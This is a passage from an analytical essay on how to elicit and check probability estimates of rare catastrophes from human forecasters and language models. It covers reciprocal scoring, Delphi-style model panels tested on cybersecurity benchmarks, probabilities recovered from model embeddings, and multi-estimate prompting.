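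Lehmann objects that this was an easy test. Participants had to predict the answers of people they probably thought knew more than they did, which gave them a good reason to look for the truth. Two equally knowledgeable groups might behave differently. A 2025 study of low-probability judgments, by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, provides the most relevant evidence for rare events. According to Lehmann, scoring people against a combination of other people's estimates made them more accurate than simply asking them did, and about as accurate as scoring them with the Brier score did.

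The method fails when the group shares a bias. Suppose every forecaster believes a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance but expects the others to say 1%, because everyone quotes that figure. Each does best by saying 1%, and they all collect the full prize. Their reports would have been the same if they had all believed 1%. In *Better scoring rules*, Sempere (2022) compares the method to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the faces that others will choose, and objects that it doesn't reward forecasters for predicting reality directly.

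Karger and colleagues recognise the danger of a shared bias. Their mathematical model rules it out by assuming that each forecaster's information is correct on average. In practice, they rely on recruiting people with strong track records, since there is little reason to expect bias from a group that has been accurate before. This is reasonable for elections and epidemics, but nobody has a track record of forecasting global catastrophes.

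People also misjudge what others think. Karger and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. Such mistakes may help to reveal beliefs. Lehmann describes a 2017 argument by Carvalho and colleagues that paying people for agreeing with others works because people wrongly assume that most others share their view. Someone who assumes this will report her own belief, including any misperception in it.

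Reciprocal scoring can still discourage experts from exaggerating a risk to get attention. An expert who thinks the other group won't exaggerate can expect to lose money if she does. But if the prize falls with the squared distance between her estimate and the other group's median, moving from 0.1% to 1% costs her almost nothing. Using the distance between the logarithms of the two numbers instead would make a tenfold exaggeration expensive.

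Participants can also coordinate on false answers. Lehmann describes an experiment by Alice Gao and colleagues in which people repeatedly played a simple game that paid them for agreement. They soon settled on false answers that paid better, while people paid a flat fee were more truthful. Two copies of a language model could agree on a false answer without coordinating, because they share whatever bias their training produced.

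### Similar tasks with known answers

Another approach is to test forecasters on questions that resemble the real one but have known answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) did this with panels of language models in *Scalable Delphi*. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates and reasons separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's views and then revise. In their version, one model plays five experts with different backgrounds.

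The known answers came from three cybersecurity benchmarks, which record how often AI agents succeed at tasks such as finding or exploiting a flaw in software. The researchers hid one success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the others in a single round. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true rates was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The models were less good at judging their own uncertainty, as their plausible ranges contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

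These results show skill at estimating success rates spread across the scale, where an error of 5 percentage points is small. The same error is fifty times as large as a probability of 1 in 1,000. The models also had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since an agent's benchmark score is not frightening. The results are therefore evidence against a general inability to estimate, but they can't rule out a distortion that appears only when the event is rare or terrible. A better substitute for a catastrophe would be an event that is both rare and terrible, such as death from a routine operation.

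Lorenz and Fritz also tested whether the estimates responded to evidence, a test that carries over more easily to catastrophes. When they hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks was −0.22 and −0.40. Guessing the average of the remaining agents can produce a negative correlation, because that average is lower when the missing agent is strong. With the names restored, the correlation rose to 0.97 and 0.92. A researcher could give a model a briefing on nuclear risk, then remove or reverse the important facts. If the estimate stays at 1% every time, it is probably a convention the model picked up from text.

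The panels' reasons were also useful. In a study of ransomware risk, the models' estimates differed systematically from those of human experts. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question's assumptions, and clearer wording produced consistent estimates. Some apparent distortions may similarly arise because people interpret the question differently.

Where no frequency exists, a calculated risk cannot reliably serve as the known answer, because the argument behind the calculation may be flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, using safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of disaster at 1 in 1,000,000 if its argument is sound, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then almost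 exactly 1 in 1,000. A forecaster who reports that figure is not exaggerating, even though it is 1,000 times the calculated risk.

### Probabilities inside the model

Researchers can also look for a probability in a model's internal activity instead of using the number it writes. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, tried this with Google's Gemma 2 9B and questions about dice. They trained a small network to compress the model's activity for each question into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the activity from those numbers. They also trained it so that reversing the sign of one number would turn the activity for "a 5" into the activity for "anything other than a 5". They read that number as the log-odds of the event, without training the network on the true probabilities.

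The table gives results for 480 new questions. The first column of figures shows how far the probabilities of an event and its opposite were from adding up to 100%. The second shows the typical error, measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| Source of the probability | Gap from 100% (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's report | 14 | 30 |
| Report, rescaled to add up to 100% | 0.2 | 32 |
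| Recovered from internal activity | 4 | 32 |
| Simple linear probe | 85 | 68 |

The recovered probabilities were much more coherent than the reports but no more accurate. Rescaling the reports made them even more coherent, but it didn't make them more accurate either. The linear probe fitted its 1,728 training questions almost perfectly but failed on new ones, so a good fit to the training set is weak evidence that a probe works.

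The coherence is also weak evidence that the recovered number is what the model believes, because the method is designed to produce coherent numbers. If the recovered numbers were always 50% for an event and 50% for its opposite, they would be perfectly coherent but contain no information. To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's "use" criterion, researchers would have to change the number inside the model and check whether the model's choices at stated odds changed too.

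Even if the recovered number does guide choices, current methods are, on this evidence, far too imprecise to tell a belief of 0.1% from one of 1%, because the typical error is 32 points. The evidence comes from Gemma 2, a small, old model, and the prompt asked for an intuitive answer. When the researchers let the model reason about an event and its opposite together, its reports became more coherent and more accurate.

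### Asking for several estimates

People can sometimes improve a guess by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang tested a similar idea on language models by asking for five estimates in one answer, each with a weight. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the trucker in the birdwatching club a 2% chance when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

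The method didn't help consistently. In one test, Jhang told the models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by 4 percentage points but raised that of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by 11. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Once the model had given its five estimates, using the weights instead of ignoring them made less than 0.1 points' difference, so the added error came from asking for weights and not from the averaging.

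None of these tests concerned events near 1 in 1,000, where an average is especially sensitive to one high estimate. If a model gives 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%, the average is 1.1%, although four of the five estimates are at or below 0.2%. If the 5% reflects a real doubt and should get equal weight, 1.1% is the model's belief. But the model may have added the 5% only because the prompt asked for more numbers. In a small pilot with GPT-4o mini, requiring five different values on an eight-point scale raised the average error from 6 percentage points to 14.
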